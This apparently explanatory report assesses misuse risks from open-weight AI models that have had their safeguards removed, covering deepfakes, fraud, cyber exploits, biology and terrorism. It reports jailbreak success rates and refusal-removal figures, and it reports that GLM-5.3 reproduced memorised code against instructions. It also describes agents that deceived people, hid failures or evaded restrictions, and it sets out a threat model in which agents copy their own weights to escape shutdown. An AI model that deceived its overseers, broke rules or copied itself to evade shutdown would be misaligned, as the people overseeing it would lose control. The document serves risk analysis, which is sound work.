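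Providers have the most influence over the largest models, which need chips that few people own. For the same reason, Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced attackers to account for most misuse of the most capable open-weight models. If the main providers all refused to run a particular dangerous derivative, a novice without special hardware would have trouble using it. Providers lose this influence as models with similar abilities become able to run on home computers. A well-funded group can also look for a less careful provider or rent bare machines.

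Companies that can intervene don't always do so. In July 2026 the European group AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit of image tools on Hugging Face. Seven of the nine leading tools would undress a woman in a photograph when given a plain request, and only 3% of tools had any moderation, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that the tools ran on Hugging Face's own hosting feature. The company could therefore have filtered requests to the tools or switched them off without finding any downloaded copies, though people could still have run the underlying models at home.

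### Tracing derivative models

A platform or provider has to identify a flawed model's descendants before it can act on them. Exact copies are easy to recognise with a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so Comfy-Org can use it to support its claim to have Runway's original.

But almost any change to a file changes its hash. Comfy-Org's archive also contains a second version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that stores the model's numbers less precisely. It should make nearly the same images, but a search for the original's hash would miss it, as it would a fine-tuned derivative.

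Platforms can ask uploaders to name the model they started from. Comfy-Org's page lists an earlier Stable Diffusion version as the parent model. The description on ckpt's page is empty, so an investigator has little more than the upload's name to work with. An uploader who expects a takedown has a strong reason not to name the parent.

Investigators should usually be able to match a lightly fine-tuned model to its parent by comparing their weights, since light fine-tuning changes them only slightly. This requires having the file, so it works for models on public sites but not for copies on private machines. Investigators might instead try to trace a suspicious image or message to a model through an invisible mark that the developer trained the model to leave in its output. Tse and colleagues point out that people can remove such marks by modifying the weights.

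Tracing is therefore most useful for finding people who would cooperate. A developer that knew which derivatives were popular could warn their makers, and the makers could warn their users. In the invented example, this might get corrected versions to many of the 15,000 people whose derivatives nobody had fixed. Tracing would do little against an attacker who had renamed a modified copy and kept it offline.

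### Legal power to order a recall

Developers can forbid certain uses in a model's licence, and a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect may stop using a model if the developer objects. Other users can ignore the terms. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act defines withdrawing an AI system as stopping it from reaching the market, and recalling one as getting it back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it.

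The provider of a closed model could do all of this from its own offices, as Anthropic did when the US government intervened. The provider of an open-weight model could take down the official page, stop offering the model through its own service and ask European companies to delete their copies, which large firms would probably do. It couldn't disable copies on other people's computers, even if it were fined. An order to the original developer also wouldn't automatically bind someone in another country who had shared a derivative of the model.

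Özcan and colleagues note that, because open-weight models are so hard to monitor after release, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages their developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who will build on the model.

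## How much harm do cheap, simple systems do in bulk?

A recall can't reach copies that people already have, and the number of available models with weak safeguards is growing quickly. In May 2026 Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models that people had modified with one popular method to remove their refusals, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News. Most of these models are much less capable than the leading closed ones, but a cheap system in constant use can still do a lot of damage in total. The clearest evidence comes from sexual images that people make of others without their consent.

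### Listings, downloads and users

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports a search of Hugging Face for models whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards. The search found 3,471 originals posted between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 per original. Compressed copies need less memory, so they run on ordinary computers. If the 6,000 models in the WXXI News count had the same mix, only about 1,800 of them would be originals.

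Even so, makers went from publishing about 89 originals a month to about 338 a month after software that automates the work came out in late 2025.

A few publishers account for most of the supply. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of 8,608 listings, found that the top 5% of publishers received over 60% of the downloads. Its search terms included "roleplay", so some of the listings may be storytelling models whose makers had no interest in safeguards. 10a Labs found that three accounts had posted 52% of the compressed copies, though 61% of the people who made originals had made only one. Platforms could shrink the public supply by acting against a handful of accounts, but this wouldn't reduce the private supply.

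The developer of one tool for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. These figures are his own, and he has an interest in his tool looking popular.

Even an accurate download count would not give the number of users, since one person's rented computer may download the same model every day and a company may serve thousands of customers from a single download. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, and the counts for some modified models are missing. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records, with duplicates removed, because the public figures are less precise.

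Most users may do nothing harmful. Suppose the 13 million downloads came from 2 million people, 1% of them tried to harm someone, and a tenth of those succeeded because of the model. That would be 2,000 people. If only 0.1% had tried, it would be 200. Every number here except the download count is invented, and researchers can't easily find the real ones when the models run on private computers.

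Software that people build on modified models is a somewhat better sign of use. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began before the surge in new models, at about the time a popular model library made existing models easier to install, so convenience seems to have mattered more than the number of models available.

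### Why weak systems can do a lot of harm

Suppose a fraudster has $1,000 to spend on messages, and each one that works brings in $500. Messages written by a person cost $1 each and fool one recipient in 200. Messages written by a weak AI system fool only one in 2,000, but they cost one cent each.

| Invented case | Messages | Victims | Money stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 1,000 | 5 | $2,500 |
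| Written by a weak AI system | 100,000 | 50 | $25,000 |

The AI system does ten times the harm even though it is a tenth as persuasive. If a successful message brings in $500, a message that costs $1 is worth sending only if its chance of success is above 0.2%. At one cent a message, the chance only has to be above 0.002%, so lower costs make it worthwhile to send many messages that are unlikely to succeed.

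The fraudster still needs 100,000 addresses, and he has to get past spam filters and move the money without getting caught. If he can handle only 20 victims, the total is $10,000. A cheaper model raises total harm most when writing the messages was the main obstacle. For someone who wanted a fake sexual image of a classmate, making a convincing picture used to be almost the only obstacle.

### Sexual images of adults

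*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making *deepfakes*, realistic fake images of real people. The models were mostly on Civitai and had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 models examined more closely, 96% depicted women. The subjects ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Making such a model takes about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

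Not all of these models are for sexual images. Civitai's rules prohibited sexual images of real people, so Hawkins and colleagues looked for sexual terms in the models' tags and descriptions, and found that many uploaders hinted at this use. For ethical reasons, they didn't generate images to check. Their count leaves out models that people share privately, and one downloaded model can produce any number of images.

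Many people who make such images never download a model. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, lists 181 websites that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude image or video. Together the sites had over 40 million unique visitors a month, and the busiest alone had 9 million. Most give away a few images and then charge, in some cases as little as $1 per image. Of the 163 sites that seemed to work in the UK on 1 April 2026, only two checked that users were over 18.

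Someone who visits three of the sites may count three times in the 40 million, and many visitors probably make nothing. But if only 1% of the 40 million (an invented share) made one image each, that would still be 400,000 images a month.

A website's operator could block these requests but has no reason to, because its business is fulfilling them. But the operator depends on other companies to bring in customers and take payments, which gives those companies some influence. Mainstream social networks sent the sites and similar apps more than 5.7 million visits, according to ISD. In March 2026, ISD could easily find such apps in Apple's and Google's app stores, but by June the same searches no longer found them. Someone who makes the images at home with a downloaded model needs none of these companies after the download.

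The two kinds of tool overlap, because a paid website can run a modified open-weight model. AI Forensics found image tools of this sort running on Hugging Face's hosting feature. A leading company's closed system can also do this harm. ISD mentions the controversy over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which generated non-consensual images on a large scale. But xAI runs Grok, so it could tighten the filters for every user at once.

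Surveys suggest that sexual deepfakes now affect many schools. Hawkins and colleagues cite one in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake. Because all the pupils in a school of 1,000 can hear about a single incident, the American figure is a better measure of awareness than of the number of victims.

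### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. Its *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third.

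The fall reversed in the first half of 2026, when analysts assessed 6,310 illegal still images, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Children are also asking for help more often with sexual pictures of themselves that they believe someone has faked. Report Remove, a British service that blocks such pictures from appearing online, received more of these reports in six months than in all of the previous year.

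| What was counted | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated still images | About 7,000 | About 4,600 | 6,310 |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | No figure |
| Children's reports of suspected fakes | No figure | 397 | 420 |

Not every suspected fake turns out to be illegal material, so a count of confirmed cases is firmer. ESCB (2026), a local child-protection board, says that 268 reports of confirmed abuse material had involved suspected fakes by the end of June.

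Downloadable models probably explain much of the rise in AI-generated abuse videos. Several open-source video models came out in 2025 and were immediately popular with offenders, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. In December 2025, analysts found 202 custom models on a single dark-web forum, according to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). Some reproduced the faces of known victims, so the new images harm children who have already suffered abuse. Hosted services add to the problem. Bots that used to fake only still pictures can now make videos, and analysts have found abuse images on chatbot sites on the ordinary web.

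AI-generated material is still a small part of the IWF's work. The charity received 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated material in 2025, up from 193, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). IWF's *Annual Report 2025* gives 311,610 confirmed reports of all kinds, so about 0.16% involved AI. The share of images could be quite different because a report may contain one picture or many. The counts also depend on where analysts look and what people send them, so they are better evidence of a trend than of the true total.

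American figures are much larger, mostly because of reports that have little to do with AI-generated images. NCMEC, the US centre that collects reports of child sexual exploitation, received 67,000 reports linked to generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's AI services and contained nothing that investigators could act on. Amazon had scanned pictures from the public web before training its models on them, and after human review it judged 99.60% of the matches to be false alarms. According to Stanford CIS, Amazon also said that none of the 380,000 reports it filed in the first half of 2025 concerned AI-generated material. A little over 7,000 of the 1.5 million reports, about 0.5%, concerned users who had generated or possessed such material.

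### Fraud and routine cybercrime

The evidence on fraud is thinner, and some of it comes from sources with a commercial interest. 10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications it examined as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing harmful software. The other 1,232 could be used for good or bad purposes. Publishing a malicious application suggests bad intent, but the application may never have harmed anyone.

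Sellers' claims about performance also need checking. One company commissioned a model without the usual refusals and reportedly puts its refusal rate at 2.2%. The average modified model seems to comply less often than that suggests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests, including requests for help with crime. They complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Some with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion, so a criminal doesn't need a large model to get an answer. However, a model that complies with a request for harmful software may still produce software that doesn't work.

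The documented cases are mostly anecdotes. WXXI News describes a criminal forum where one user wanted to make scam calls with AI and another recommended a tool for removing a model's safeguards. The exchange is good evidence of interest, but neither user is known to have defrauded anyone that way. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of modified models in cybercrime, says the biggest obstacle to studying such models is finding them.

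Records like Anthropic's count of 832 banned accounts exist only for hosted models. Known cases would therefore make it look as if criminals prefer closed models even if most had moved to private copies of open-weight models.

### Accidents at home and at work

Weakly constrained systems also harm people who use them in good faith. An office that runs its own open-weight model usually sets up a server, a program that waits for requests from other computers. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) warn in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* that insecure default settings and configuration mistakes often expose these servers. A stranger who found one might be able to use the model at the office's expense or read what the staff typed into it. Better refusal training wouldn't help, because the fault is in the software around the model.

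Agents can do more damage because they act on the user's behalf. OpenClaw, for example, is open-source software that lets a model carry out tasks on the user's computer, with access to whichever files and accounts the user allows. Suppose 100,000 people each give an agent ten tasks a day, and the agent destroys something valuable in one task per million. That makes 365 losses a year. Accidents can become more common even as agents become more reliable, because people may use them more. If a better model halves the error rate but people trust it with four times as many tasks, the losses double to 730 a year.

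A child using a talking toy may be too young to recognise bad advice. A manufacturer might put a small open-weight model in a toy bear and fine-tune it to sound friendly, which could weaken its refusals without anyone noticing. If 50,000 bears each have three conversations a day and one conversation in 100,000 goes badly wrong, there would be about three dangerous conversations every two days across all the bears. If the model runs inside the toy, the manufacturer may learn of the problem only when a parent complains. Hosted products have failed children too. WXXI News notes that some parents have accused AI chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves.

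### When many products share one model

The problem gets worse if a dozen toymakers use the same small model, because any flaw in it would affect them all. Engineers call this *correlated failure*.

Suppose there are *n* products, and each has a probability *p* of developing a serious flaw in a given year. The expected number of flawed products is *np*, whatever they have in common. The *standard deviation*, which measures how far a typical year is from the average, depends on the correlation *ρ* between products:

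standard deviation = √(*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*])

If 100 products each have a 1% chance of being flawed in a given year, the expected number is one flawed product a year. If the flaws are independent, *ρ* is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1, so three flawed products would be a bad year. If the products are always flawed together, *ρ* is 1 and the standard deviation is about 10. In 99 years out of 100 no product is flawed, and in the other year all 100 are. A regulator who looked at only a few years without flaws could not tell whether the products had perfect models or shared one slightly risky model.

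Real products fall between these extremes, since makers choose different versions and add their own filters. But many products share the same underlying models. Of the applications that 10a Labs found, 499 (30%) use one family of modified models, largely because a popular model library offers it by default. Default settings can also spread a weakness, as with the exposed servers that Hou and colleagues describe.

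*When Models Meet Users* (2026) reviews earlier research that supports this concern. One study found that serious security flaws in open-source AI projects can spread to the projects that build on them. Another found that models with the same parent are often more like each other than like the parent, so a tester who finds a fault in one should probably check its siblings. But product makers may have little information to go on. Developers disclosed the training data for only 14% of 159,000 models on Hugging Face.

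### What would remain with only well-guarded services?

If every AI system were a well-guarded service, some people would give up on a harmful project and others would do it another way. Let *w* be the share of a harm that involves weakly constrained systems, and *s* the share of those cases that would happen anyway by other means. Then:

share of the harm that remains = 1 − *w*(1 − *s*)

For fake sexual images, *w* is probably high and *s* fairly low. People made them with photo-editing software long before AI, but that took skill and time. Hawkins and colleagues note that the output filters on closed models often make such images harder to produce. A determined offender might go back to editing by hand, but a teenager using a free trial to get back at someone probably wouldn't. If *w* were 0.9 and *s* were 0.2, about 28% of the harm would remain. These values, like those for fraud below,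 are guesses.

The same reasoning applies to AI-generated abuse images of children, but new rules for services would not remove the copies of the models that offenders already hold. They would also leave nearly all of the abuse material that the IWF deals with, since only about one in 600 of the reports it confirmed in 2025 involved realistic AI-generated material.

Good safeguards would reduce fraud much less. A request for a polite message asking a customer to confirm a payment looks the same whether it comes from a bank or a thief, so even a careful service will often write the message. Criminals also ran enormous frauds before they had AI. If *w* were 0.3 and *s* were 0.9, 97% of the harm would remain. A provider could do better by watching for suspicious patterns across many requests, such as one customer writing to thousands of strangers in the name of several banks.

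The effect on accidents depends on what the service guards against. Exposed home and office servers would disappear, because nobody would be running their own model. Agents would still delete the wrong files if people gave them access to everything. A service that made users approve every deletion would prevent many of those losses, at least until users began approving deletions out of habit.

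## Do weak constraints make a catastrophe more likely?

Fraud and fake images do most of their damage through their numbers, but one attack on a power grid or one engineered epidemic could do more harm than a great many of them. Such attacks take far more skill, and weakly constrained AI can now supply much of the skill needed for cyberattacks. Since late August 2026, anyone has been able to download a model that builds working exploits about as often as one that Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The evidence on biological weapons and on AI systems escaping human control is much more limited.

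### How GLM-5.3 became public

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, it was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself from start to finish, and Anthropic expected other models to follow. Restricting it gave defenders time to look for flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

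In mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, whose base model has 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks, so its skill wasn't just a by-product of better coding. Z.ai first gave access to selected security partners while it spent two weeks on further tests and stronger safeguards. It then published the weights, less than five months after the restricted release of Mythos Preview. It had already acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the weights after publication.

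Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws on which Kimi K3 had never achieved a full takeover. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). A second test required the model to take full control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded, according to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Tom's Hardware).

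Both differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance. The low success rates are also less reassuring than they look, because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 72% of the time. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, so the 410 attempts were probably ten at each. But if GLM-5.3 solved the same five every time and never solved the rest, trying again would not help. The pattern is probably somewhere in between.

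Anthropic also had people work with the model. With less than an hour of a researcher's attention over a day, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In another trial, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two known flaws into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices. These results show how much time these models can save a security researcher, but not that a novice could do the same, because a novice might not know where to start or recognise a promising lead.

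### Did anyone else find the same?

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may be losing customers to cheaper open-weight models. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic was also considering a stock-market listing. There is evidence besides Anthropic's own word for at least its findings on capability.

CAISI published a separate assessment on 17 September. Kumari reports that CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by then and placed it about four months behind the leading American models. Only vetted users could use some of those American models, so the lag would be shorter against models available to any customer.

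Z.ai's own figures are consistent with this, though nobody had independently verified them when Baptista and Chen reported them. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, the less restricted model that Anthropic offered to trusted partners from June. This score appears to give credit for partial progress, which would explain why it is so much higher than the 12% of attempts that produced a complete exploit. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to match the model Anthropic restricted in April but not its successor.

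The security company Irregular ran the officially released version of GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model; GLM-5.2 had never finished one of the company's long scenarios. In separate evaluations, leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 scenarios, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The Straits Times reports in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that the model that completed 9 of 10 was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and that the tests were not identical.

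| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete browser exploits | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | Anthropic |
| Full control of a program | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% | Anthropic |
| ExploitBench score | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Z.ai |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 | Z.ai |
| Multi-stage attacks completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set | Irregular |

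Irregular also found that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source software. This is a reason to discount some of these successes, because remembering the original code makes a planted flaw much easier to spot. Memorised code wouldn't reveal a flaw that was there from the start, so it can't fully explain the unknown browser flaws that Anthropic's researcher found. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memorised code too, so the problem affects comparisons between models less than it affects claims about what any one model can do.

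### Weak refusals, expensive hardware

GLM-5.3 refused an openly malicious request in Anthropic's tests, but Fasano and colleagues found that simple ways around its safeguards worked between 64% and 100% of the time. None worked against Claude with its safeguards on. The 100% figure is for a modified copy of GLM-5.3. Nobody could make such a copy of Claude without its weights, so that part of the comparison reflects how the models were released more than the quality of their refusal training. Z.ai has less excuse for the other figures. CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits, so the company had some warning before it released GLM-5.3.

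Kumari reports that modification cut the refusal rate from over 90% to about 3% and 2% on two of three sets of harmful requests, and left general scientific ability broadly similar. Tom's Hardware reports higher refusal rates after modification, 6% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for Flash, perhaps because it averages the sets. It also reports that modifying Flash cost about $4,400 in rented computing. Several developers published modified copies of GLM-5.3 within days of its release, so other people didn't have to pay to modify it themselves.

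They did need somewhere to run the model. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up about 700 gigabytes, far more than a home graphics card can hold. Tom's Hardware calculates that 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422 on a machine with eight data-centre chips, which rents for about $30 an hour. The site says this may be the biggest obstacle for would-be attackers.

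That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes the machine writes one token at a time for a single user. Such machines usually handle many requests at once and read text much faster than they write it. Even if a criminal group used the machine for only one job, eight hours would cost about $240. That might deter a curious teenager, but a group that expects to extort thousands of dollars from each victim could easily afford it.

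An exploit is also only one part of a catastrophic attack. The attacker still has to reach the right computer, move through the network and cause damage that engineers can't quickly repair. Some states could do all this before GLM-5.3 existed, so the added danger comes mainly from groups that wanted to do it but lacked the experts. Nobody knows how many such groups exist. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the model's lax safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. The tests support that conclusion, but they don't measure the change in the number of serious attacks.

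Evidence from real attacks was still sparse in August. Axios mentions research that found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. However, open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so the model involved may have been open or closed. GLM-5.2 had also been used for defense. Hugging Face used it to investigate the July breach by OpenAI's models, after safeguards on the leading American models kept them from helping.

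### Biological weapons and laboratory skill

A computer can both write an exploit and run it, but someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to do physical work. They have to obtain materials, handle them safely and get living organisms to behave as expected, and much of the skill for this comes from practice.

Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without.

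Those percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could have missed even a substantial effect. A rough calculation gives a 95% range of 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio between the two success rates, so AI could have nearly tripled a novice's chance of success or cut it by four fifths. But the result is good evidence against a dramatic effect, because the trial would have shown it if mid-2025 models had turned most novices into competent laboratory workers.

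The trial can't show what later models can do. Anthropic says tests of its 2025 models clearly showed that they could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer say this about its current ones. That uncertainty is far from proof that the newer models provide uplift. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have come out by October 2026. Since open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by less than a year, the models people can now download are probably better than those the novices used.

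Better advice could increase the risk even if it did not improve laboratory skill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice has a 10% chance of producing a sound plan and a 5% chance of carrying it out, for an overall chance of 0.5%. A model that guaranteed a sound plan would raise the overall chance tenfold, to 5%. To raise it further, the model would also have to improve the practical work, and controls on materials would still help.

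The trial also provides no evidence about trained people, who already have the practical skills. All five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 involved working scientists. In one, a relay service with a dozen customers got Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on helping a virus evade the immune system. In another, a researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. A grant application is far from a weapon, but these people may have laboratories and colleagues, so a model that saves them time could add more risk than one that teaches a beginner.

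Intent is especially hard to judge in such cases. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. An AI company that read every request could still misjudge the purpose of the work, because the people making the requests might not know it themselves.

### Willingness to help with terrorism

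Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting technology, ran a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. It tried to measure both whether models would answer and whether their answers would be of practical help, because a model may answer and still give useless advice. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Each test was a single question with no second attempt after a refusal, so a persistent user would probably have got more help.

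The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned about the danger but supplied the material anyway. About a third of all answers, or roughly three quarters of those that weren't outright refusals, gave real help beyond what ordinary web searches would turn up. Compliance for the same technical content ranged from 17% to 42%, depending on the reason the user gave.

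Closed models weren't consistently stricter than open-weight ones. The two safest were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. Unlike Claude, Falcon3 can be downloaded, and anyone who does so can try to remove its refusals. Two models in the pilot had already had their refusals removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

Those last figures measure only willingness to answer. Suppose a modified model answers every request and 30% of its answers are useful, while a stronger model answers 40% of requests and 75% of its answers are useful. Both give 30 useful answers per 100 requests. The modified model would give more if it kept the stronger model's abilities, as GLM-5.3 seems largely to have done.

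Even an answer that graders judge accurate may not lead to a working weapon, and nobody could responsibly test whether it does. Tech Against Terrorism also tracks real incidents, and has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI provided operational help. These are linked to over 70 deaths. Those people might have died even if the attackers hadn't used AI, but the incidents show that violent people already use these systems. The records also give risk modelers some evidence of how often this happens, which they would otherwise have to guess.

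### Serious misuse of closed models

Much of the best-documented serious misuse involves closed models. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted cyber operations that included one by a Russian-speaking spy whose methods match those of a known state group. He used Claude to automate much of a campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security products detected his software, AI agents rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. He also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

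Criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. They also breached a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another attack, they used one stolen credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

The report also describes weapons work. A small freelance team with ties to a Russian university developed software that would let drones choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. Another user, in China, built a program for planning attacks on air defences and set its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

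These people used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that ordinary customers use. None of them needed a model without safeguards, or even Anthropic's most capable one. One attacker worked for about three weeks with an access key stolen from a victim, and an identity check does little when the account belongs to an honest company. So a closed model can provide a lot of uplift before its developer notices.

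Still, Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, so we can't tell from them how common such misuse is. They also date from a period when the best closed models were well ahead of any downloadable model. The virologists who reached Claude through a relay service evidently thought a leading American model was worth the trouble. As open-weight models improve, attackers will have less reason to put up with bans and blocked requests.

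### Why private misuse rarely enters the record

The user in China also ran a model on his own internal network and connected it to the same targeting program. Anthropic could see this because he was using Claude for the rest of the project. If he had used only the private model, the company would have had nothing to investigate, and the public would probably never have heard of him.

This is a *detection bias*, meaning that some cases are more likely than others to enter the record:

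recorded cases = actual cases × chance that someone detects and reports each one

The invented figures below show how misleading the record can be when that chance is unknown.

| Invented case | Actual cases | Chance of detection and report | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted models | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Private copies, if misuse is hard to detect | 300 | 2% | 6 |
| Private copies, if it is as easy to detect | 20 | 30% | 6 |

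In both scenarios, the record contains five times as many incidents with hosted models as with privately run ones. If private misuse is hard to detect, it is actually three times as common as hosted misuse, and if it is easy to detect, it is a fifth as common. An analyst who knows only the recorded totals can't tell which scenario is true. Because of this bias, the shortage of recorded private cases is weak evidence of safety, but the bias isn't evidence that hundreds of private cases exist.

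The bias should be smaller for completed attacks than for planning. A company that finds its customers' data for sale knows that someone has broken in, whichever model the thief used, and police may find a private model when they seize the thief's computer. Investigators are still likely to miss how much the model contributed. Nobody would overlook a long blackout or an epidemic, so the record of catastrophes is much more complete than the record of failed attempts, but an early warning would have to come from the failed attempts.

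A provider that looks hard for misuse and publishes what it finds will seem to have a worse problem than one that doesn't look. Judging providers by the number of published cases would therefore penalise the companies that supply most of the evidence.

### The dispute over loss of control

An AI system could also cause a catastrophe without an attacker, by acting against its operators' wishes in a way they cannot stop. Researchers call this *loss of control*, and they disagree about whether publishing weights makes it more likely.

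Tse and colleagues, from Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, deliberately leave loss of control out of their framework for open-weight models. They see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse than closed release, and say they will add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the known incidents so far support it. The model that broke into Hugging Face in July was a closed model that OpenAI was testing. Reuters, cited by The Straits Times, counted at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions. There was no evidence that any of these agents had escaped their operators' control by themselves, as agents at American companies had.

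Detection bias applies here too, because a large company has logs and staff to work out what its agents did, while someone running an agent at home may have neither. The leading companies also have the most capable models, so they tend to encounter such problems first. No open-weight model is known to have escaped, but that may be partly because these models were much weaker until recently.

An open-weight model can have many operators, any of whom might be careless, but a closed model can have just as many customers who connect it to their computers and leave it unattended. The number of operators is therefore a reason to include loss of control only if the people running private copies are more careless, or if the copies themselves behave worse.

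There is some reason to think the copies might. Tse and colleagues say elsewhere in the same framework that fine-tuning by the community adds unpredictable behaviour, and that open release widens every category of threat source, including misalignment. This is hard to reconcile with leaving out loss of control. GLM-5.3 itself also misbehaved in one of Irregular's tests. Pogorelec reports that it repeatedly reproduced code from memory to reach the right answers, despite clear instructions not to. This is a minor breach and far from an escape, but such behaviour is more worrying in a model that can break into computers.

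The stronger argument is that nobody can shut down every private copy at once, as a host can with the copies it runs. Each private operator can still switch off their own. Suppose agents got out of control ten times a year with either kind of model, and that hosts stopped eight of the ten in time while private operators stopped six. Four incidents would continue instead of two, which is worse but not a difference between safety and disaster. (These figures are invented.)

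The gap would widen if agents could copy themselves. An agent running on a closed model would have to steal its own weights, which its developer guards. One running on GLM-5.3 could download them from a public site and start a copy on another machine, which would keep running if the operator switched off the original. The agent would still need data-centre chips and a way to pay for or hack into them, so this may be beyond current open-weight models. Copying becomes easier as models get better at hacking and need less hardware.

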